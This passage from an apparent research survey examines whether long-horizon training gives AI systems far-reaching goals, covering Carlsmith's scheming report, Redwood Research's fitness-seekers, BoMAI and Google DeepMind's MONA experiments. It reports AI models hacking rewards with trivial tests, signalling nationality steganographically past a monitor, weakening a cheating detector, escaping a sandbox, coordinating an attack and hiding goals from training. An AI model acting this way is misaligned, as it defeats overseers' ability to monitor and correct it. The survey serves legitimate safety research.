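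A commenter who mostly sided with Soares replied that the post claims only a correlation between ability and wanting, and that whether people can see and control the wants is a separate question. Christiano answered that, in that case, it would be clearer to show people the agents that already pursue goals and explain why they would be frightening if their goals conflicted with ours. By then the two were close to agreement, with the question of control still open.

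Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, saw reason for optimism about control in how the agents of 2023 were built. People wrote the instructions and the surrounding software that kept the model working in a loop, and anyone could read the agent's intermediate aims in its written reasoning. The long-range direction came from the part of the system that people understood. Greenblatt added that this would stop being true if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' ability came from it rather than from imitating people or following human-designed procedures. Developers have since made reinforcement learning on long tasks a standard part of training. How much of an agent's ability comes from it is unclear, but this reason for optimism is weaker than it was in 2023.

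Steven Byrnes, who later reviewed Soares's post, thought its main point was correct and familiar, and listed ways an agent that pursues long-term goals might still be safe. The agent could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to outweigh those goals when they conflict. Its drive to finish the job could be of a kind that wouldn't lead it to turn on its overseers. Or developers could avoid building agents that pursue long-term goals on their own, and keep people in the loop.

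### Six months of work, rated by the hour

Greenblatt's comment describes one way to keep people in the loop. An AI works towards an objective that takes six months, and a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help the objective. Training uses only those ratings. In the terms used here, the optimisation horizon is one hour and the reward is non-myopic approval.

Suppose an agent has to build a working payroll system for a large company in 26 weeks, at 40 hours a week, or 1,040 hours in all. In the third week, it can spend an hour on a screen that the client will see or on automatic tests that will catch faults in the fourth month. With outcome reward, the agent learns whether the project succeeded only at the end, and the hour of testing gets the same credit as each of the other 1,039 hours. With hourly review, a rater who knows the risks of untested software scores the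 tests higher than the screen, and the agent gets the credit the same day, so it can learn to write tests without caring about what happens in the fourth month.

In the third month, the company switches to a different bank and half the payment code stops working. The rater can see that the old plan no longer works and gives high ratings to work on a new one. The project returns to its target, as Soares says it must, but the rater is the one keeping the target in mind. The agent wants, at most, a good rating for the hour, though one could say that agent and rater together want the payroll system. Greenblatt compares the agent to an employee who thinks only about today, working for a manager who thinks about next year.

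Hourly review lowers performance when the rater ranks options wrongly. Suppose redesigning the database would raise a project's chance of success by ten percentage points, but it looks like a wasted week, so the rater values it at two points. A routine repair would add three points, but the rater values it at four. The agent learns to do the repair, which leaves the project's chance of success seven points lower than the redesign would have. If the rater undervalued both options by the same proportion, there would be no loss, because the redesign would still rank higher. The losses are therefore concentrated where the agent predicts long-term effects better than the rater does, and they grow as agents improve.

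Review also takes time. If judging an hour of work takes ten minutes, one run through the project needs 173 hours of a skilled person's attention, or more than four full working weeks. Training on outcomes alone, though, would give the developer only two rounds of feedback a year. Greenblatt notes that feedback on final results is very expensive even when the task takes two hours, and learning the value of a single decision can take tens of thousands of attempts. For six-month tasks, the alternative to hourly review is therefore a method that nobody could run in full. For a day-long programming job with automatic tests, outcome reward is practical, so choosing hourly review gives up much more.

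Greenblatt left open whether the overall penalty would be large. An agent trained this way would learn to do what raters expect to turn out well. That is likely to differ from what works best, and Greenblatt thought the differences made danger less likely. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with MONA, described in a later section, measure the penalty in small settings.

### Whether anyone needs far-sighted AI

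Carlsmith makes a similar case with the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but has no idea how. They ask an AI for a plan, and then for the next step as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward it gets for each proposal, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI gets the most reward by proposing them, and the person ends up on a path to the billion. The AI plans a year ahead, although it cares only about the reward for its next proposal.

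The example works only if checking a step is easier than inventing one. If the person is easy to fool, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, which is bad for the person but far from a plan to take over the world. Carlsmith accepts several other worries as fair. Some important tasks may be too hard to check. Developers may lack enough control over a model's goals to keep them short-term. Someone could fairly easily convert a powerful short-sighted agent into a far-sighted one, and training far-sighted agents directly may produce better results.

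Carlsmith argues that much safety research doesn't require training AIs to have long-term goals. Finding bugs, running short experiments and writing papers under supervision all fit within short timescales. But Carlsmith thinks people may well train such goals anyway. Companies want to be profitable next year, and even safety training can concern distant outcomes, since a developer wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb that will go off in ten years.

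In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that far-sighted AI would have less of an advantage than people assume. They point out that an AI takeover needs more than a powerful AI with long-term goals. In several key fields, AIs with long-term goals would also have to be the only powerful ones, because otherwise they would face people equipped with short-term AIs that are nearly as good. Their test case is a pair of companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI.

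Barak and Edelman expect the human-led company to stay competitive because skill at processing information gives less of an advantage as the horizon gets longer. Powerful weather models beat simple ones over days, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods, and Barak and Edelman think business and politics are unpredictable in the same way. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which the future chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and future doctors about 1.2. If raw cognitive skill were the key to long-term leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top of the scale.

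In a long reply, Christiano called this the weakest part of the essay. He argued that companies choose their chief executives imperfectly, that experience counts for a lot, and that the test measures only some of the abilities that matter. He added that chief executives' high pay and ability to move between companies suggest, if anything, that cognitive ability has large effects on how a firm does. That seems right, and the Swedish figures are weak evidence about an AI that could combine top scores with more experience than any person could acquire.

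Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and similar settings, and that its signal might shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. Long episodes do weaken the signal, but developers now train agents on long tasks. Barak and Edelman also argued that a system trained on short-term reward has no reason to develop long-term goals unless those goals correlate with the reward. Their example is a language model that could make its text easy to predict by writing "blah" over and over. The first few would score badly, but after that each "blah" would be nearly certain. Models don't do this, because training scores each prediction separately on text that people wrote. The example is sound for that kind of training, but it doesn't establish a general rule, as the far-sighted learners in Krueger and colleagues' game showed.

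Christiano's main objection was that competition can produce long-term goals even when every customer wants only short-term work. For example, a business that uses an AI to write code could use process reward, based on reading the code and the AI's explanation of it, or outcome reward, based on running the code and watching what users report in the first hour. Running the code is the better test, so competition favours it, but it also rewards an AI that hides faults by altering logs or faking user reports. Suppose the business discovers the tampering a week later, labels those cases as bad and trains on them. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people will discover within a week, which extends its goal horizon from an hour to a week. If 5% of AIs had long-term goals and 95% did not, the same process would weed out the 95%, because they would tamper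 carelessly. Christiano guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem under the training methods of the time.

One reply was that a business that employs a dishonest AI is harmed by it, as it would be by a dishonest accountant, and so has every reason to fix the problem properly. The counterargument was that retraining cheaply makes the visible problem disappear, whether or not it fixes the cause, while most of the eventual damage falls on other people. Barak suggested dividing the work among AIs with separate, measurable objectives, so that one writes the code and another earns reward for finding its bugs. Christiano liked the idea but doubted how far it would scale. He compared it to people who know nothing about software supervising the senior engineers who build Amazon, when those engineers care only about looking good today.

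Christiano still agreed with much of the essay, including its claim that short, well-defined decisions would be AI's comparative advantage. He thought a deliberate focus on narrow systems could significantly delay the point when alignment problems become fatal, though not indefinitely.

### Which premises today's agents test

AI agents in 2026 often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. These jobs require recovering from errors, so the agents' success confirms the part of Soares's argument that links long tasks to steering round obstacles. On the behavioural definition, wanting has increased along with the ability to do long tasks. But that definition makes the link almost automatic, so this confirmation does little to settle the dispute with Christiano.

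*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate question of how consistently agents pursue a goal by analyzing their failures. Models attempted each task at least 30 times, and the paper split their error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. An agent that always passes nine tests out of ten and always fails the tenth has an error of 0.1, all of it bias. An agent that passes each of the ten tests 90% of the time, failing at random, also has an error of 0.1, but 90% of that is variance. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. On programming tasks, this share was higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same task, although the two groups scored about the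 same.

This fits Soares's claim that agents which wander tend to fail. It fits less well with the fear that an agent failing at its assigned task is steadily pursuing another one. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks got larger, they learned where the target was sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it. But the study used 2025 models, and the agents of 2026 must be better at staying on course to finish the long jobs they do. Its tasks also had known right answers, so the results are little evidence about hidden goals in open-ended work.

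Today's agents provide almost no evidence about what they are steering towards. An agent that finishes its job may want the job done, a high score, or something else that finishing the job serves, and the result is the same in each case. A 2026 coding agent will drop one project and take up another when a user tells it to. This supports Christiano's view, because a strong fixed goal would get in the way of switching. It doesn't rule out a weaker standing want, such as a want for reward, that every project happens to satisfy.

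Barak and Edelman's central hypothesis is also largely untested. They count writing software as short-term work however long it takes, because someone can judge the finished product on its own merits. A long-term goal would be something like maximising a company's value over ten years. An agent that works alone for a week and delivers a program that passes its tests is a short-term AI by this definition, and a very useful one, as they predicted.

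Another commenter under Soares's post tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. The commenter gave a 70% chance that, by December 2025, AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. The commenter was 85% confident that, if this happened, AIs as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it, but did not know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. Another reader replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about that definition, and that nobody yet understood agency well enough to supply one.

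## What goals longer training episodes reward

Nobody can tell from a completed task what goal the agent was pursuing. The training procedure gives slightly more evidence, because training can respond only to what happens before scoring, which limits the goals a developer can reward. Much of Carlsmith's report on scheming builds on this limit.

### The incentivized episode

Carlsmith uses "episode" in a strict sense, the *incentivized episode*, which is the period after an action in which its consequences can still affect the gradients, the small adjustments that training makes to the model. Training corrects a model for neglecting consequences within that period, but not for neglecting later ones. The period can't be longer than the training run. A run from 1 January to 1 July, for example, can't correct a model for ignoring what its actions lead to eight months later.

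A week-long episode, like a five-minute one, gives no direct reward for caring about next year. Training can still produce a model that cares about it. Suppose a developer trains a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within the ten minutes, or it might learn to want coins with no time limit. The second is a *beyond-episode goal*, and it earns the same reward as the first as long as the model never has to choose between coins now and coins later. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for a few billion years and so can't have selected people for the effects of their actions in a trillion years, although some people care about that future anyway.

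Carlsmith illustrates the limit with a small game. Each day, an agent either takes one point for itself or gives ten points to the next day's agent. With one-day episodes, ordinary policy-gradient training teaches the agent to take the point, because the ten points arrive a day later and count towards a different action. Krueger and colleagues found this in a similar game. If the developer instead makes the episode a week long and credits each action with all the reward from then until the end of the week, giving earns ten points and taking earns one, so the agent learns to give on the first six days. On the seventh day, it learns to take, because the ten points would fall into the next week.

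Developers usually use "episode" to mean a natural unit of work, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the *intuitive episode* and warns that it may not match the incentivized one. Training on text prediction, for example, favours thinking ahead, even though each prediction gets its own score and might seem to be its own episode. This happens because in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the computation at one word feeds into the predictions of later words. Training on the score for the fiftieth word therefore also adjusts the computation at the tenth, and the model learns to prepare for words it hasn't reached.

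Selection between models can also lengthen the incentivized episode, as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' game, though the pressure may be weak. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft and are trained after every game. The developer then keeps the agent that does best in the last game. Picking one agent out of 1,000 provides about ten bits of information, while 100 games, each won or lost, can provide each agent with up to 100 bits.

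### Why longer episodes may still lengthen goals

Carlsmith thinks longer training episodes make beyond-episode goals at least somewhat more likely, even though the basic argument against such goals, that training never directly rewards them, applies equally to episodes lasting five minutes or a month.

The most concrete reason is that long episodes train the habits of thought a model needs to pursue far-reaching goals. A model trained on month-long episodes is used to working out the distant effects of its actions and predicts them better. If it then acquires a far-reaching goal, from whatever source, it already has most of what it needs to pursue it, whereas a model that has only ever looked five minutes ahead would have to acquire the habits as well as the goal. Carlsmith also suggests, more speculatively, that long episodes give a model more occasion to think about things beyond the episode,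 which it could then come to have goals about. Finally, Carlsmith has a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a whole year is more likely to drop the time limit altogether than one trained to care about five minutes, but admits to having no good justification for it.

The game provides another reason, which doesn't depend on assumptions about habits of thought. An agent that cares about every week gives on all seven days. With one-day episodes, it would go against its training every day and forfeit the only point its own action could earn. With week-long episodes, it goes against its training on one day in seven, and its actions earn 60 points a week out of a possible 61. With month-long episodes, the gap is proportionately smaller still. As episodes get longer, a far-sighted agent behaves more like one that cares only about the current episode, so training does less to separate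 them. Rewards in real tasks are less neat, but the two kinds of goal will often conflict near the end of an episode, which is a smaller share of a long episode.

Developers can create such conflicts on purpose. A developer who suspects that a model wants coins for all time can offer it a choice between a few coins now and many after the episode ends, then train it not to choose the later coins. Carlsmith sees this as a reason for optimism, but only while the model doesn't understand that it is in training. A model that does understand can take the few coins now to keep its goal and collect more coins later.

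### Judging short work by distant results

A developer can use short episodes to train an agent for results that are years away. A company that wants an agent to maximise profit over the next year could have a judge score each afternoon's work by how much it seems likely to add to that profit, much as the rater scored each hour of the payroll project. Carlsmith treats this as a separate route to beyond-episode goals that becomes more attractive as the intended task gets longer.

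The developer in this case wants the model to aim at long-term profit, but training can't check for that goal because the gradients depend on the judge's opinion on the day, before the profit is known. If the judge is shrewd and hard to manipulate, the model may do best by aiming at profit itself, like an employee who gets good reviews without thinking about the reviewer. If the judge is easier to please than to satisfy honestly, the model may learn to aim at the judge's approval, which is a short-term goal and a worse outcome for the company. Safety and usefulness conflict here, since the better this training works as the company intended, the further into the future the model's goals reach.

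Carlsmith expects goals trained on a judge's predictions to be less predictable than goals trained on real outcomes. A judge may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but miss that it will also poison a river. Training on the actual results would score this plan differently from one that succeeds without poisoning the river, but the judge gives both the same score, so the model could end up with either kind of goal. How far ahead the model looks is limited only by how far ahead the judge looks, not by the episode's length.

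*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which Alex Mallen wrote for the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research in May 2026, suggests chaining forecasts together to get long-range work from models that care only about the short term. Suppose a developer wants to know in January what a company's profit will be in December. The model predicts what the February forecast will be, and the developer scores that prediction in February. The February forecast is scored in March, and so on until the last forecast, which the developer scores against the actual profit. No episode lasts more than about a month. If every forecast is right on average about the next one, the January forecast is right on average about December. Redwood Research would not make long-term measurements the main source of reward, because a model that learns to respond to them may also respond to long-term promises from people other than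 its developers.

### A week or a month

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, agreed in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers might accidentally train AIs to deceive them, and that this could even be likely. But Shah didn't expect anyone to train on year-long episodes, and guessed that reinforcement learning would run "over a week or a month at most". With week-long episodes, the natural prediction is a model that takes any opportunity to get a high score by the end of the week, whether or not it does the work honestly. Shah thinks an AI's goals would have to reach much further ahead than that to give it a reason to take over the world.

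The summary of the interview published by its host, Rob Wiblin, includes the line "for now, we're running it over a week at most". In the transcript, this is a guess about the future, not a statement about the present, and it begins with "maybe" and allows for a month. Shah also opened the interview by saying "these opinions are mine alone", so neither version discloses how long Google DeepMind's training episodes are. Wiblin recorded the interview on 4 December 2025 and published it in June 2026.

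Shah's prediction rests partly on the claim that training gives no direct reward for anything after the episode, which is true of an episode of any length. It also assumes that a week or a month is too short for a model to gain much by seizing control. Whether that holds depends on how much an AI can do in a month. Carlsmith points out that a model that seeks only reward within the episode behaves more like a schemer as episodes lengthen. In a month-long episode, it has a reason to join any attempt to take over the reward process that would increase its reward before the month ends.

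Shah accepted that no argument rules out the possibility that a model that learns to deceive on short tasks will go on to deceive on long ones, and claimed only that this shouldn't be the default expectation. That seems a fair reading of the theory, which doesn't settle how likely this is.

### Routes to goals beyond the episode

One reason a model may develop goals that extend beyond the training episode is that goals without time limits are simpler. "Solve this maths problem" is a complete goal, while "solve it, but stop caring after five minutes" adds a condition. Carlsmith suggests that goals come without time limits by default, so a model that had five minutes for a problem may still care whether someone solves it afterwards. Training would penalise the model if it spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century, but not if it had the same concern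 and worked on the problem.

Simplicity favours goals without a time limit over goals with one, whatever the limit is. "A month" is no more complicated than "five minutes", so this gives no special reason to fear long episodes. Some short-term goals also don't mention time at all. For example, a model that wants its answer to be honest doesn't care what the answer later causes.

Models may also measure time differently from people. If a model learns to finish within 100 clicks, it is unclear how much calendar time that limit allows in the real world, where one click may take a second and another may require a three-day wait for a reply. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if its limit happens to translate into the right amount of calendar time.

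Models can also acquire far-sighted goals through imitation. Language models first learn to continue text that people wrote, and people make plans that span decades. A model playing the role of a company's founder may reproduce the founder's long-term ambitions along with the founder's prose, even if every episode of its later training ended within an hour and no reward ever selected for those ambitions.

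Gradient descent might also lengthen a model's goal because doing so raises reward. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity during the episode, which earns it mediocre scores. If it wanted to satisfy its curiosity over the indefinite future, and understood that it was in training, it would have a reason to score well now so that its developers released it unchanged. The longer-term goal would then bring higher reward. Carlsmith doubts that training could easily make this change, since gradient descent takes tiny steps and each one has to raise reward by itself. A slightly longer horizon wouldn't turn the model into a schemer if it still couldn't escape retraining within that horizon. Carlsmith compares the change to turning a man who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by adjusting his brain a little at a time. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out,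 partly because intuitions about what small steps can achieve have been wrong before, as with the evolution of the eye.

### Reward now or reward for all copies

A reward-seeker can also have short-term or long-term aims. An *on-episode reward-seeker* wants a high score only on its current episode, so it doesn't care what happens after it is scored. A *beyond-episode reward-seeker* also wants high scores on later episodes, or for every copy of the same model. This gives it a reason to protect its goal from retraining and to help its other copies, which makes it close to being a schemer.

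A model's idea of itself may affect whether it seeks reward only for its current episode or for all its copies. The text that models learn from usually refers to an AI by one name, as if all its copies were a single individual, and developers often train a consistent character on top of that. A model that starts to seek reward may then seek it for everything that shares its name. There is a little evidence for this from an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on its tasks was asked to write instructions for a cheating detector. It reasoned about how to weaken the detector without anyone noticing, even though the detector would not be used on its current episode. But its developers had built it specifically to show reward hacking, so it may not represent models in general use.

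Training corrects beyond-episode reward-seeking only when episodes affect one another. Suppose a model does a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for honestly reporting any cheating. A model that cares about reward for all its copies might hide the cheating so that developers don't fix the loophole, and it would lose reward on the report. A similar conflict arises when several copies work on the same program and each earns reward only for its own part, because a copy that stops to help another loses time. When episodes are completely isolated, the case Demski describes, training can't favour either within-episode or beyond-episode reward-seekers. Developers who isolate episodes to limit a model's influence therefore also remove the training pressure against caring about reward beyond the episode.

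Even when the pressure exists, a capable model might respond by hiding its wider concerns during training. Safety researchers who weighed these considerations in 2026 gave tentative odds for the kinds of reward-seeker likely in the near future: 55% for on-episode, 25% for beyond-episode and hiding it, and 20% for beyond-episode and not hiding it. These guesses apply only to models that turn out to be reward-seekers. They are less reassuring than Shah's default prediction because they give beyond-episode concerns a 45% share.

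Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, January 2026) widens the category of reward-seekers to models whose goal is whatever gets their behaviour selected. One kind seeks credit only for its current action. When the only reward is a final score, every action gets the same credit, so this kind behaves just like an on-episode reward-seeker and training can't separate the two. Another kind seeks to be released and kept in use, and will give up reward for that.

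Redwood Research argues that developers could unintentionally move from a model that seeks reward only within the episode to one whose concerns extend beyond it. An on-episode reward-seeker is fairly easy to catch because it has little to lose. If its developers truthfully offer it control of its own reward inside an isolated computer, it should accept, even if they will then never release it. If the developers respond by training against whatever the test revealed, or by discarding models until one passes, they favor models that care about being released, as well as schemers, because both pass such tests. Each round of testing and retraining works like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' game, and the survivors may be the models whose concerns reach furthest. Developers can avoid some of this by keeping certain tests out of training, but then models may keep failing them.

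Goals might also lengthen after training. If a model that wants reward is given work that clearly earns none, it is unclear what it would pursue. It might behave as though it were still in training, or fall back on other motives. Redwood Research worries that a single copy could take up an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass the goal on through shared notes or memory. Most long-term goals give a copy a reason to spread them, while a goal such as "maximise my current reward" does not, so long-term goals should be more likely to spread. Redwood Research cites the precedent of xAI's Grok, copies of which kept calling themselves "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X for a period, although that shows a character trait spreading rather than a plan.

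### Does long training make models care about consequences?

A more pessimistic argument from May 2026 is that long episodes change what kind of system a model is. A model learning to predict text has no reason to gather power, because nothing it does can change the words it will have to predict next. Reinforcement learning instead credits each action according to what it leads to, and the longer the episode, the more that credit depends on the action's effects and the less on its own merits. With enough of this training, on enough kinds of problems, a model would come to choose actions for their results in general, and would then have a reason to want money, access and computing power whatever its aim is.

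On this view, today's models are fairly safe because most of their character comes from imitation, which happens before reinforcement learning and seems to have a stronger effect. Being decent also barely hinders a model in solving maths problems, so reinforcement learning has put little pressure on that decency. But the protection would weaken as developers lengthen tasks and devote a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. The prediction is that competition will make them do so, because a laboratory that held back would lose its lead.

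The mechanism is plausible but doesn't fully support the conclusion. Crediting actions for their effects teaches a model to care about effects within the episode. A model trained on week-long episodes could plan carefully for that week and be indifferent to what happens afterward. For it to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, one of the other routes would still have to operate. Imitation is one of those routes, even though this account treats it as protecting models. The argument does show why a model might want resources within a long episode, which can be dangerous even if the model has no goals beyond it.

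### When an episode-bound goal is harmless

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes conditions under which an agent of any intelligence would have no use for power over the outside world. The agent, called BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. The operator can't leave until the episode ends, and a time limit ensures that it does.

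The agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_{m−1}

where j is the current step and m is the number of steps in the episode. No later reward appears in the sum. While the episode lasts, nothing the agent does can reach the outside world. Once the door opens, the agent's text can influence the world through the operator, but by then all the rewards for the episode are in. A plan to seize a bank or a government would therefore do nothing for the sum, and an agent that saw exactly how to carry it out would still have no reason to. The box doesn't have to stop the agent from affecting the world. It removes the benefit to the agent of affecting the world in any particular way.

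Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this reasoning. The computer stores the rewards, and someone could alter its memory later. The agent has to learn how its rewards arise. If nobody had ever tampered with the computer, the agent's experience would fit equally well with the theory that the reward is what the operator gave and the theory that it is the number in the computer's memory. An agent that believed the second theory might try to trick the operator into setting off events outside the room that end with someone changing that number.

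Their remedy is to make the agent prefer theories that use little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. A theory that needs ten more cells than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight if β is 0.5, and a ten-billionth if β is 0.1. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take extra memory, so the agent should end up believing that the outside world has no bearing on its current rewards. Cohen and colleagues proved that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on such harmless theories approaches 1. They also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor whose choices it sometimes follows while it learns.

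The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent has to consider a set of theories that includes the true theory of the world, and such a set is so large that nobody could run the agent. Accurate theories in which outside events matter must also need more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues supported this only with the observation that, among programs that did well on a set of games, those playing in larger environments used more memory. The proof also puts no limit on how long "eventually" takes. And the agent may still mislead the operator, because a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a right one. Cohen and colleagues don't regard that as a dangerous failure, since the agent has no ambitions outside the room and people can keep adjusting the set-up until it works.

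The agent's short-sightedness is also an assumption. Cohen and colleagues wrote the sum of the episode's rewards into the agent's decision rule, so it can't have a goal beyond the episode. A language model's goals come from training instead, and they may extend past the episode. If a model cares what happens after the door opens, a sealed room is no reassurance.

Some training on coding tasks comes fairly close to the sealed room. If a model fixes a bug on an isolated computer and the tests run after it has stopped, the outside world can't affect its score. Agents that work for days on the open internet don't meet this condition, even if they care about nothing beyond the episode. An agent with a week to build and sell a product can send messages, open accounts and rent computers on Monday, and all of these can improve its result on Friday. The sealed room was meant to prevent this kind of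 outside influence from being useful within the episode. Isolation can also fail during a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so that it could post a result on a public website. OpenAI adds that such models may act "over hours, days, or even weeks", though their training episodes may not be that long.

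The danger from an on-episode reward-seeker therefore depends on how much it can do before its score is final. Redwood Research adds that the model's belief about the length of its episode is what counts. A model that expects a score after building one small test program has almost no chance of gaining control of the world and using it to raise that score in time. A model that regards its whole period of use as one long episode has a much better chance. Agents in separate episodes might also work together, each for its own reward. A joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research found OpenAI agents coordinating a multi-day attack on another company, though a later section takes up the question of what those agents wanted.

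Redwood Research suggests giving such models smaller jobs. A developer could ask many agents to make one part of training slightly more efficient, each with a small budget and its own reward, instead of asking one agent to advance the state of AI. Each agent would have less time, less reach, and less reason to protect the others. Redwood Research expects the agents to cooperate less well on the overall project, as happens in a bureaucracy, and thinks companies may accept this drawback only after seeing enough serious misbehaviour from agents with larger jobs.

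## Experiments that shorten the optimisation horizon

Smaller tasks limit what an agent can gain by planning far ahead. A developer could instead keep the task long and credit each action only for what happens immediately after it. Google DeepMind tested this idea as MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score through a strategy its developers don't want, using at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Flattery is a *single-step* hack, because the agent needs only one answer that pleases the rater more than the truth would. Multi-step hacks can be much harder to catch, because an early step can undermine the check on a later one, and an agent that acts for long enough can reach situations that no human judge has ever seen.

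### One step of reward plus a forecast

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, up to the end of the episode. One-step optimisation keeps only R₁. An agent trained that way has no reason to do useful work whose reward arrives later, so MONA gives it a second source of reward. In each state sᵢ, the agent should choose the action aᵢ that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

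Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment and rᴬ is non-myopic approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, an AI model that applies written principles, or a research team that spends thousands of hours studying the likely consequences of one action. The overseer must not look at what happened after the agent acted.

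Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent can get foresight from the reward, when a person considers the future while scoring an action, or from the optimisation, when training passes later rewards back to earlier actions. MONA removes the second source, which is the only one that can teach an agent a plan no person understands.

They also proved a theorem about what each kind of agent has a reason to influence. They represent the episode as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An action affects the next state, and each state affects the one after it and the reward that comes with it. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. Under ordinary training, every later reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, only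 the immediate reward and the approval count, and the paths to them pass through no state beyond the one the action directly produces. The agent therefore has no control incentive over any state or reward after that.

The model still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by misleading the rater about what an action will do. The theorem also covers only the training objective, so it doesn't show how far ahead the model's own goals extend.

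One-step credit would at least let training distinguish between two motives that a single final score rewards equally. A model that wants reward for the whole episode would sometimes give up approval now to earn more later. MONA would train that habit away, but it would not penalise a model that wants credit only for its current action. Redwood Research expects models of the second kind to have more varied aims than ordinary reward-seekers, which should make it harder for copies of a model to cooperate towards a shared goal.

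### An agent that sets its own exam

In the first experiment, an agent based on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small Python problems in two steps. It wrote ten test cases, each with an input and its expected output, and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code earned up to one point for the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small deduction for length. The researchers measured the code's actual quality with separate tests not used in training.

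Both agents received the same rewards at the same steps. The only difference was that ordinary training passed the reward for the code back to the test-writing step, and MONA did not. The score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. Suppose an agent writes ten thorough tests and its code passes seven of them. Ignoring the deduction for length, ordinary training gives the test-writing step 0.1 for the tests and 0.7 for the code, or 0.8 in total. If the agent writes ten easy tests that are just as correct and its code passes all of them, the total is 1.1. Under MONA, the step gets 0.1 either way, so training does not favour the easy tests.

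After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests and wrong code that passed them. When asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its function returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent learned to return a constant. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents did better on their own tests, while the MONA agents did better on the separate tests.

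Gemini had already learned to solve such problems well, so the researchers artificially weakened it by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. This left room for training to improve it. In an early version of the experiment, the model tried to cheat so rarely that it learned safe behaviour under both methods.

### Nationality in the tone of a summary

The second experiment asked the same model to judge invented loan applications. The model summarised each application, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor, again a fixed copy of the model, deducted points if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality. By design, cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) gave the right answer for 70% of applications. Nationality gave it for all of them, because the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject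 English ones. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and an agent that used it could reach 1.

Over five runs, the ordinary agents scored close to the maximum, and the monitor rarely flagged anything. They had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. One application came from a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality, the summary described the same figures as leaving very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities without changing the correct answers sharply reduced the ordinary agents' scores, which shows that their decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect their scores.

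The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded summaries for mentioning nationality, and the agent still conveyed it indirectly, through tone. They suspect that earlier safety training had made Gemini unlikely to mention nationality, so it learned the indirect method first.

To check whether this was really a multi-step hack, they had a fixed model make the decision from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the fixed model did almost as well as the agent, so the slanted summary was enough to sway the decision by itself. Later the agent did much better than the fixed model, because it had learned to send a signal in its first step and read it in its second. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) trained a different model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on a version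 of this task, and that model's summaries also came to depend on nationality.

### A longer horizon makes the hack pay

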